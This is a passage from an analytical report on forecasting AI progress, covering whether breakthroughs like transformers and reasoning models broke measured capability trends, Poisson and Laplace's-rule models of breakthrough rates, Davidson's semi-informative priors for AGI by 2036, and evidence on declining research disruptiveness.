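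Newer work gives data a larger role. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared the effects of improving the model and improving its training text. For the model, they compared GPT-2, from 2019, with the much more recent OLMo-2. For the text, they compared a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted with a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to pick out useful text. They found that the data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Both models are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs.

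Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents both explanations as plausible. Most software progress may have come from better data, and much of the measured gain may have come from scaling up a handful of changes whose value grows with compute. The two explanations affect a count of breakthroughs differently, because better data came from many rounds of collecting and filtering that nobody would list as one event, while the handful of changes would include the transformer.

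Some progress also stays inside companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the differences in performance between models into the effects of scale, advances that all developers share, lasting advantages of particular companies, and a remainder. Shared advances multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period, but they explain only 3% to 10% of the differences. The remainder, 32% to 47%, is specific to individual models and has no identified cause. It would include innovations that a company made during the period and kept to itself, which a list of famous advances would miss.

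### Do reasoning models explain the speed-up of 2024?

The clearest break in a measured AI trend came in 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the record scores between December 2021 and December 2025, and finds that the best fit changes slope on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or about 1.9 times as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). Only 17 models set records in the period, but two lines still fitted better than one in most of Epoch AI's resampled datasets.

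Reasoning models seem to come too late to explain the break, because OpenAI released the first one five months after its estimated date. Epoch AI's interval for that date also ends in August 2024, a month before the release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same objection about the time horizon. It dates the faster growth from February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. But Epoch AI puts the break in METR's data in October 2024, so even for a single series the date is uncertain by more than half a year.

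Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could show a change of slope but not a jump. If reasoning models caused both, the steeper line would have to start early to reach the higher scores in time.

Epoch AI's newer scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. In September 2024 o1-mini scored 136.6, beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of 130. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. If we trace the faster trend back from o1-mini, it meets the slower one around January 2024, eight months before anyone could use a reasoning model. A break in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a cause that arrived in September. By the same scores, the initial jump equaled about ten months of progress at the slower rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

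Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump when it compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of each record and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. For any single measure, some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so a gradual speed-up remains possible.

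WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for this setting. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The break may therefore be narrower than a general acceleration in AI capabilities, though it covers the area that matters most for automating software engineering.

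Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months. Companies did more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. If most of the gain came from the extra compute, the 2024 advance would resemble GPT-3, where the gain came from a larger compute budget. But the extra compute was useful only because the new training method worked, so it seems reasonable to count these changes together as one breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes a little more than a year and a half.

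Human feedback had no comparable effect on the index. InstructGPT scored 104.6 in January 2022, below the 109.0 that Google's GLaM had scored a month earlier. GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, scored almost nine points above any earlier model, but its confidence interval runs from 104 to 122. The feedback may have improved the models' usefulness more than their scores. Gundlach and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions makes it more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

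### Counting the breakthroughs

The tally below is original to this report. It covers nearly 17 years, from the start of 2010 to late 2026, and some of its judgments are debatable.

| Candidate | Did it change the field's methods? | Did it break a measured trend? | Did it break the trend in software engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Yes | Unclear, because the earlier record is too short | No trend to compare |
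| Transformer (2017) | Yes | Unclear, because a large gain arrived over several years | No trend to compare |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Probably not, apart from spending | No sign of it, on poor data |
| Human feedback (2022) | Yes | No clear sign | No |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| **Count** | 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| **Rate** | One every 3 to 4 years | One every 6 to 17 years | One every 17 years, or every 8 if we start in 2019 |

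The rate in the first column is close to the "every couple of years" that Greenblatt rejects. A stricter definition of a field-changing breakthrough would give a lower rate. For example, Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, describes an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His first two ages begin with AlexNet and GPT-3, but the transformer falls in the middle of the first. Another researcher, by contrast, calls the transformer a paradigm shift and reasoning models a standard breakthrough.

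The second column depends mostly on the transformer. Ho and colleagues' estimate of its gain equals about two years of progress at the pace they estimate, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2017 equals about four years at the same pace. This would have been a clear jump if everyone had switched at once. But developers adopted the transformer gradually and its advantage grew with their budgets, so it is unclear whether it broke the trend.

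Greenblatt's claim is about the third column. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so AlexNet and the transformer came before there was a trend to break, and Greenblatt considers the values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 dubious. Since 2019 there has been one probable break, the speed-up from threefold to tenfold growth a year that *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes. One break in eight years and one in 17 are both compatible with "more like every 10 years", but we cannot tell from a single event which is closer. If we attribute the 2024 speed-up to spending, there have been no breaks at all.

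The count may also be too low because it starts from famous advances and could miss a break that came from better data or a company's unpublished methods. Recent advances are especially easy to miss, because an innovation whose value grows with compute can look modest in early, small experiments. No candidate in the table is later than 2024, although METR measured a further speed-up at Anthropic from October 2025. Outsiders can't easily check that evidence. According to Globaia, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, included unreleased models, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

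Even the third column may be too generous for the forecast that Greenblatt was disputing. Suppose a second breakthrough like reasoning models had arrived when he wrote, in November 2025, doubling the pace of growth and adding a jump of ten months. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached a little under 200 hours by the end of 2026, about a month of full-time work, instead of the 16 hours he extrapolated. In the timeline he thought Anthropic's prediction required, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months by September 2026. A single breakthrough would have had to be bigger than reasoning models to make that possible, and the third column contains none that big.

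## How does a count of past breakthroughs become a probability?

AI's record contains at most one probable break in the trend for software engineering. To forecast from that count, we need to convert it into the probability of another break by a given date. This is easy if we know the breakthrough rate, but we can't estimate that rate well from a single event. For an event that has never happened, such as the full automation of AI research, we have no past cases to count.

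### The constant-rate model

The simplest model assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate. A long wait does not make the next one more likely, and a recent breakthrough does not make it less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If the rate is r per year, the chance of at least one breakthrough in the next t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. To see why, divide the t years into n short intervals. Each interval has a chance of about rt/n of containing a breakthrough, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt).

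| Breakthrough rate | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years (r = 0.1) | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| One every two years (r = 0.5) | 39% | 78% | 92% |

These are roughly the two rates Greenblatt contrasts. At his preferred rate of one breakthrough every ten years, a five-year period has half a breakthrough on average. The chance of at least one is 39% rather than 50%, because some five-year periods have two or more.

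The table also shows that his argument from rarity is a good reason to doubt very early dates, but not dates in the 2030s. He was writing in late 2025 about a deadline in early 2027, and a 10% chance per year makes a breakthrough before then unlikely. At the same rate, the chance reaches 63% within ten years.

### How little one event tells us about the rate

Suppose we have watched a field for ten years and seen one breakthrough. The obvious estimate of the rate is 0.1 a year, but much higher or lower rates could have produced the same record. At 0.56 a year, we would expect between five and six breakthroughs in ten years, and the chance of seeing no more than one is 2.5%. At 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years, the chance of seeing even one is also 2.5%. These two rates are the limits of a 95% confidence interval. Both of Greenblatt's rates fall inside it, so one event in ten years is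 too little evidence to tell whether he is right.

The chance of a breakthrough within five years is about 1% at the interval's lower limit and 94% at its upper limit. More data would narrow this range, but slowly. Ten breakthroughs in a century would also give an estimated rate of 0.1 a year, with an interval of 0.048 to 0.18, and the five-year chance would still range from 21% to 60%.

A forecaster who needs a single number can average over the possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, work out this average. They begin with a prior, which is a set of beliefs held before seeing the evidence. Theirs gives a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 the same weight as one between 0.1 and 1, so that the answer does not depend on whether we measure time in months or years. After S events in T years, the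 chance of no event in the next t years is then

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

When S is zero, the formula wrongly gives a 100% chance that nothing will happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary event, a "virtual success", which changes the exponent to −(S + 1).

| Method, after one event in ten years | Within one year | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the rate is exactly 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 39% |
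| Average over rates, no virtual success | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| Average over rates, one virtual success | 17% | 41% | 56% |

Averaging lowers the forecast in the second row because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A very high true rate raises the chance of a breakthrough only a little further, while a very low one can reduce it almost to zero. Adding the virtual success raises the forecast by more than averaging lowers it, because it treats the record as if it contained two events. With so little data, a seemingly technical assumption can raise the five-year forecast from 33% to 56%.

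The estimate also depends on when the record starts. If it starts at the first known event, Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving that event out, because a record chosen this way was certain to contain it. Someone who starts the history of AI breakthroughs in 2012 because AlexNet appeared that year should not count AlexNet. The software engineering trend has had one probable break. The chance of another within five years is 23% if we use a 17-year record and no virtual success, and 62% if we start in 2019, when METR's series begins, and add one virtual success.

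### Laplace's rule and events that have never happened

A forecast of AGI or fully automated research has to deal with a record of zero events. One traditional tool is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. He supposed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes in N trials, the probability of success in the next one is

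(S + 1)/(N + 2)

This is the success rate we would get after adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the record. An event that has never happened therefore still gets a probability above zero.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

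But Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejects this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. A forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 failures, because only those failures lower it. The same mistake would lead us to expect a building finished a month ago to stand for about another month, although we know that most buildings last much longer.

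The rule also gives different answers depending on how we divide time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a trial is a decade, the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. If a trial is a year, the chance of another quiet decade is 11/21, or 52%. Their own formula gives 50% however we divide the time, but its estimates can still be too optimistic. After one year without AGI, it would put the chance of AGI in the second year at 50%. They warn that it performs badly when the record is short and we have good reason to expect a long wait.

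### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

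If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures and with v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Davidson's central case for calendar years has a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

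363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The remaining 16/379, or about 4%, is the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If we ignored the 64 failures, the chance would be about 5%. So decades without AGI are weak evidence against it for somebody who expected it to take centuries.

Epoch AI's summary of the framework, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, apparently a confusion with this result. Starting from 4% would have given about a 15% probability of AGI by 2036.

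The first-trial probability has more influence than any other input. At 1/1000 the result falls to 1.5%, and at 1/100 it rises to 8.9%. The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and 100 years of research fail. The chance then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thinks the drop is too small with ten and too large with a tenth, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In his central case, choosing 0.5 lowers the result from 4.2% to 3.6%.

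The start date also matters little unless it is very early. Moving it to 2000, when people could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's, raises the result to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, adds thousands of failures and reduces the result to 0.2%. Because ancient societies made little technological progress in a typical year, Davidson also tries giving those years less weight, using population or economic growth, and the result is about 3%.

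### Where does 1/300 come from?

Nobody can observe the first-trial probability of AGI, so Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 |
| Possible transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps below 1/300 |
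| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most relevant. Its 11 past achievements took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out ambitious projects that failed. He allows for this in his estimate of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within 100 years.

The second class helps show whether a first-trial probability is too high. Scientists are also trying to build many other transformative technologies, and giving all of them a high first-trial probability would predict several arrivals every decade. The third class contains only two past transformations, and Davidson concedes that neither may have been as large as AGI would be.

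He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100. The framework shows how this judgement affects the forecast, but the forecaster still has to make it.

### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

A calendar year contains far more AI research now than it did in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast under either definition.

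AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so trials arrive roughly two and a half times as fast. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 164 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as about 41. With these numbers, the earlier calculation gives 41/504, or about 8%. Faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances, so the forecast doubles instead of rising two and a half times.

In his third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. This amount grows even faster, because computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it.

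| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures are again for AGI by 2036. The compute row depends on more speculative assumptions than the others. For example, half the weight in its central estimate goes to a later start, when developers first used about as much compute as a human brain would in two weeks. The estimate also averages two guesses about spending on the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. The lower guess now looks much too low, because leading projects already cost about $100 million when forecasters were debating Sempere's figures.

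To combine the three definitions, Davidson gives each a starting weight of 30% and reserves the last 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then shifts weight away from the definitions that made the failure to build AGI by 2020 less likely. This gives a central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. The low end comes from choosing several cautious inputs together and the high end from choosing several aggressive ones, so the range is not a confidence interval.

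### Why 8% is not a current forecast

Davidson asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the amount of AI research and the absence of AGI. He leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving because he wants a starting point that other evidence can then move.

By the end of 2025, Davidson's calendar-year calculation had 69 failures, with 11 years left until the end of 2036. Updating it lowers the chance of AGI by then from 16/379 to 11/379, or about 3%. AI systems improved enormously from 2021 to 2025, but the calculation counts each of those years only as a failure to produce AGI. Davidson's combined estimate likewise falls from 8% to 4.6% if we assume no AGI by 2025.

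He adds that the framework is less useful when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizon trend believe they can measure this for AI research. If they are right, the trend should count for much more than the prior. The prior is most useful to people who doubt that the time horizon measures progress towards automation.

The method also depends on which event we are forecasting. AI has had a few trend-breaking breakthroughs, so we can roughly estimate their rate from its own history. There are no past cases of AGI, so that estimate has to come from other fields. Full automation of AI research has no past cases either, but it is a different event from AGI and might come earlier. Davidson acknowledges that his way of choosing inputs would probably not reflect a small change in the definition of AGI. We therefore cannot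 use his 8% to work out how much more likely an automated coder or automated researcher is than AGI.

### If several achievements are needed

AGI might require several separate achievements, such as reliable planning and the ability to learn from few examples. Davidson builds a "conjunctive" version of his framework in which each achievement has its own first-trial probability, and AGI arrives only when all are complete. If the achievements are independent, we can multiply their probabilities.

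Assuming that AGI requires several achievements instead of one raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100. Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, because he had already allowed for several requirements when choosing 1/300. With two achievements, each then needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. The two are very unlikely to both be complete in the first few years, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

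This result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If we knew that several were still missing after 64 years, the forecast would fall sharply. Using Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 50%, Davidson gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one achievement is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. But these figures rest on the very strong assumption that the achievements are independent. Even if researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 achievements, that would not raise the model's probability of completing the last three.

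Under the constant-rate model, the assumed rate of breakthroughs matters even more if automation needs two breakthroughs rather than one. At one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of at least one within five years is 39%, and the chance of at least two is 9%. At one every two years, the chances are 92% and 71%.

### Do mathematical conjectures follow a constant rate?

Mathematical conjectures offer a possible test of the constant-rate assumption, because we often know when a conjecture was proposed and when it was resolved. According to Davidson, AI Impacts studied notable conjectures that were not explicitly chosen for their difficulty, and found that an open one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. If every conjecture had this chance each year, half would still be open after about 118 years.

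However, an average of 1/170 does not show that the rate is constant. To test that, we would have to compare conjectures that have been open for different lengths of time, and even a falling rate would be ambiguous. If 50 easy conjectures each had a 10% chance of being solved each year and 50 hard ones each had a 1% chance, mathematicians would solve about 5.5% of the group in the first year. After 20 years, most of the remaining conjectures would be hard ones and the yearly rate would have dropped to about 2%, although no conjecture had become harder.

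Davidson's model also predicts that the rate at which conjectures are proved falls as they age. It assumes a constant chance of success whose value we don't know, so each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. A rate that rose with age would count against the model, and might mean that mathematicians gradually build the tools they need. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, and he considers mathematical conjectures the least informative of his four reference classes.

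### What is a "first trial"?

Some critics think the framework is misconceived because an invention's chance of success changes from year to year. Even thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb. By the early nineteenth century some inventors could make expensive bulbs that soon burned out, and by the late nineteenth century a practical bulb was almost inevitable. On this view, we cannot identify a first trial, and even if we could, its probability of success would not help us estimate that of later trials.

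A defender of the framework pointed out that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the light bulb filament, each with a similar chance of working. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer history. A constant chance of success per trial may describe that search well, but not the decades of work that made it possible.

Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. He replies that we can start counting later, once success has become possible, or require several steps in sequence, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. When he held the chance of AGI within 100 years fixed, the yearly chances in the step-by-step version came within a factor of two of those in the simple version after about 50 years. By 2020, AI research had been going on for longer than that.

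His most general reply is that we do not have to believe in trials. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of research and a 50% chance within 299. Anyone who finds those figures reasonable can accept the forecast without deciding what happened on the first trial. He expects other reasonable curves through similar figures to change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this is not conclusive.

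This answers the complaint that a first trial has no clear meaning, but not the critic's point about prerequisites. An observer in 1870 who knew about the existing light bulbs could have made a much better forecast than one who knew only how many years inventors had been trying. Davidson's framework deliberately limits us to knowing how long people have been trying.

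## Do breakthroughs come more often as more people and machines look for them?

Under the constant-rate model, a breakthrough is as likely in 2026 as it was in 2012, even though many more people now work on AI research and AI helps them. If more research leads to more breakthroughs, a rate estimated from past years will be too low. However, a larger field makes more progress in an ordinary year, so a breakthrough has to be bigger to stand out from the trend.

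### The case for a rising rate

One reply to Greenblatt's estimate of a breakthrough every ten years or so proposed measuring the rate per unit of research instead of per year. The commenter took his figure to describe the 2010s and suggested three adjustments. The first multiplies the rate by the growth in the number of machine-learning researchers since then. The next is a discount, because many newcomers have less experience, go over known ground and design weaker experiments. The last is an increase for AI assistance, which may let each researcher run more novel experiments per month and may also improve the worst ones. The underlying model is

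breakthroughs per year = researchers × experiments per researcher per year × chance that an experiment leads to a breakthrough

Suppose the field has three times as many researchers as it had in the 2010s, which is roughly what Davidson's growth rate of 11% a year implies for 2015 to 2026. If the newcomers are half as productive as the original researchers, the field does twice as much useful research (1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2), and the average wait for a breakthrough falls from ten years to five. If AI also lets everybody run 50% more experiments, the wait falls to 3.3 years. But if the newcomers are only a tenth as productive and AI adds nothing, the wait falls only to 8.3 years.

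The commenter estimates a wait of 4 to 6 years instead of 8 to 12, which doubles the rate. Under the constant-rate model, this would raise the chance of a breakthrough within five years from 39% to 63%. However, the commenter does not calculate this doubling from data, and offers it only as what to expect if the rate gradually improves over the next five years. Nobody has measured how many novel experiments AI researchers run, how much AI assistance adds to that number, how productive the newcomers are, or how often an experiment leads to a breakthrough. Even if we measured how much research had sped up, we would not know how many more novel experiments people run, because they might spend the time saved on larger versions of familiar ones.

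The chance per experiment could also fall if researchers find the easy ideas first. The commenter expects plenty of easy ideas to remain, because the human brain learns from far fewer examples than current AI and uses far less energy. The commenter reasons that if evolution found such good learning methods through an undirected search, there are probably many others, and people who search deliberately should find some of them sooner. This argument gives more reason to think such methods exist than to think they are easy to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and acted on a vast number of animals.

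### Why a larger field may break its trend less often

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt instead argues that trend-breaking breakthroughs should become rarer as AI research grows. He bases this on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent quantities varies less than the quantities themselves.

Suppose a year's progress is the sum of N independent contributions, each with an average size of m and a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of s. The total then averages Nm. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up across independent contributions, so the total has a standard deviation of s√N. As a share of the total, the typical fluctuation is

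s√N / Nm = (s/m) / √N

With 100 times as many contributions, relative fluctuations in progress are ten times smaller. If progress used to vary by 30% from year to year, it would now vary by 3%.

A field can have more breakthroughs but fewer breaks in its trend. If it has one major advance every ten years, that advance stands out clearly in the year it arrives. If the field grows until it has 100 times as many such advances, there will be ten a year on average, and between 7 and 13 in about three years out of four. The trend then consists of these advances, so one more no longer breaks it.

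A forecaster who extends a trend needs to know how often progress breaks from it, because the trend already reflects a growing number of researchers. Progress would rise above the trend if research effort started to grow faster, for example because of AI assistance, but that would be feedback from partial automation, not a breakthrough.

### How heavy tails weaken the argument

Greenblatt concedes that the argument is less clear if research progress is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few contributions are far larger than the rest. In a common model of heavy tails, the chance that a contribution is larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.5, contributions larger than 10x are only about 32 times as rare as those larger than x.

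When α is below 2, the standard deviation is infinite and the calculation above no longer works. We can instead estimate how large the biggest contribution is likely to be. With N contributions, the expected number larger than x is proportional to N × x^(−α). The biggest is roughly the size at which this number falls to one, so it grows in proportion to N^(1/α). As long as α is above 1, the total still grows in proportion to N. Relative to the total, the biggest contribution, which dominates the fluctuations, therefore changes in proportion to

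N^(1/α) / N = N^(1/α − 1)

If α is 1.5, this is N^(−1/3), so with 100 times as many contributions, relative fluctuations shrink by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10.

The effect on how often breaks happen is even larger. To break the trend, a contribution must equal some fixed share of the total, so the required size grows with N. The expected number of contributions that large is proportional to N × N^(−α), or N^(1−α). The last column of the table uses this formula for the heavy-tailed cases.

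| Distribution of contributions | With 100 times as many, relative fluctuations shrink by a factor of | A break that used to come every 10 years now comes about every |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | 10 | Practically never |
| Heavy tails, α = 1.5 | 4.6 | 100 years |
| Heavy tails, α = 1.2 | 2.2 | 25 years |
| Heavy tails, α = 1.1 | 1.5 | 16 years |

With thin tails, a year good enough to come only once in ten years is about 1.3 standard deviations above average. After the field has grown, a year that exceeds the average by the same percentage is 13 standard deviations above it. But the field's growth makes little difference when the exponent is close to 1. At 1 or below, the average contribution is infinite in this model, so a single contribution can outweigh much of the rest however large the field gets.

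Nobody has measured the tail exponent for AI research. The tail is probably heavy if the transformer alone accounts for between a fifth and nearly three quarters of algorithmic progress in pretraining, as the studies by Ho, Gundlach and their colleagues suggest. But one case is not enough to determine whether the exponent is nearer 1.1 or 1.5.

The argument also assumes that contributions are independent, but AI researchers mostly work on the same kind of model, and one discovery can make thousands of other projects more productive. Shared influences like this do not average out. If each pair of contributions had a correlation of 0.01, going from 100 contributions to 10,000 would shrink relative fluctuations by a factor of 1.4 instead of ten.

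A hundredfold increase would also take about 44 years at 11% a year. At that rate, the field would grow to 2.8 times its size in ten years. With a tail exponent of 1.5, a break in the trend that comes every ten years would then come about every 17. If breakthroughs rose in proportion to research effort, the same growth would nearly triple their number. The commenter and Greenblatt could both be right, because one counts breakthroughs and the other counts breaks in the trend.

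### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Data from other fields can test whether breakthroughs keep pace with effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. They found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall at about 6.8% a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues report similar declines across a range of industries, products and firms.

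If AI research resembled the chip industry, its productivity would fall by 6.8% a year while its workforce grew by 11%. Useful effort would then grow by only about 3.5% a year and take 20 years to double, instead of less than seven if productivity stayed constant. The comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues measure steady growth, not breakthroughs. But it shows that a field can add many researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate.

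Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that exponential growth is an odd standard for judging whether ideas have become harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. Unsurprisingly, this takes 18 or 25 times as many people, but each researcher still adds far more density than before.

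This objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it matters less for forecasts of AI research automation. The time horizon trend is exponential, so a breakthrough departs from it only if it raises the horizon by a large percentage, rather than by a fixed number of hours. Bloom and colleagues' measure is therefore the relevant one.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

A second group of studies tries to count important advances directly. The best known is by Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which *Nature* published in 2023. They used the CD index, which scores a paper or patent by how later work cites it:

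CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The researchers counted citations over five years. A score near 1 means later authors used the paper without the work it built on, and a score near −1 means they used both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

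Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score in each broad field fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010. Across 3.9 million patents, it fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year hardly changed, even though researchers published far more. If AI followed this pattern, tripling the field would barely change the yearly number of breakthroughs, so the commenter's adjustment for a larger field would be close to zero.

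### How much of the decline is real?

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute most of the decline to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references has no B or R, so it scores 1 once anyone cites it. On their account, average scores fell mainly because databases improved and such entries became less common. When they removed these entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. They then checked 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents against the original documents, and 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work.

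In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply that their critics' data included much that was not research, such as editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. When they left out papers without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. With their critics' statistical adjustment, the score for papers fell by 0.082. That is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), but much smaller than the fall in the original averages, which dropped from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Disruptiveness probably did decline, but by less than the first study reported.

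Another problem with the patent results is that the original data omit citations to patents from before 1976, as Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) point out in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*. One patent from 1980 cites 13 earlier ones, all from 1958 to 1974, so it appears in the data with no references. Later patents mostly cite recent ones, so they lose fewer references. Macher and colleagues restored the missing citations and found that the omission explained 88% of the decline. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, rising especially sharply in information technology.

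This evidence is more favorable to the commenter's argument, but a doubling over 36 years is growth of only about 2% a year. The commenter's doubling since the 2010s would require growth several times faster.

The trend in breakthrough patents depends on how researchers identify them. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of more than six million patents in which the CD index declined steadily between 1980 and 2017, while a measure based on the patents' wording rose and fell with the economy. If AI breakthroughs also follow spending, they may come faster during an investment boom and slow down after it, whatever the long-run trend.

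### Is AI different?

Wu and colleagues catalogue 105 studies of disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. The total is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the five authors also wrote the original *Nature* paper, and they found studies mainly by looking for work that cited it or three related papers. But some of the studies don't use citations to measure disruptiveness. One, based on the text of American patents, finds that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

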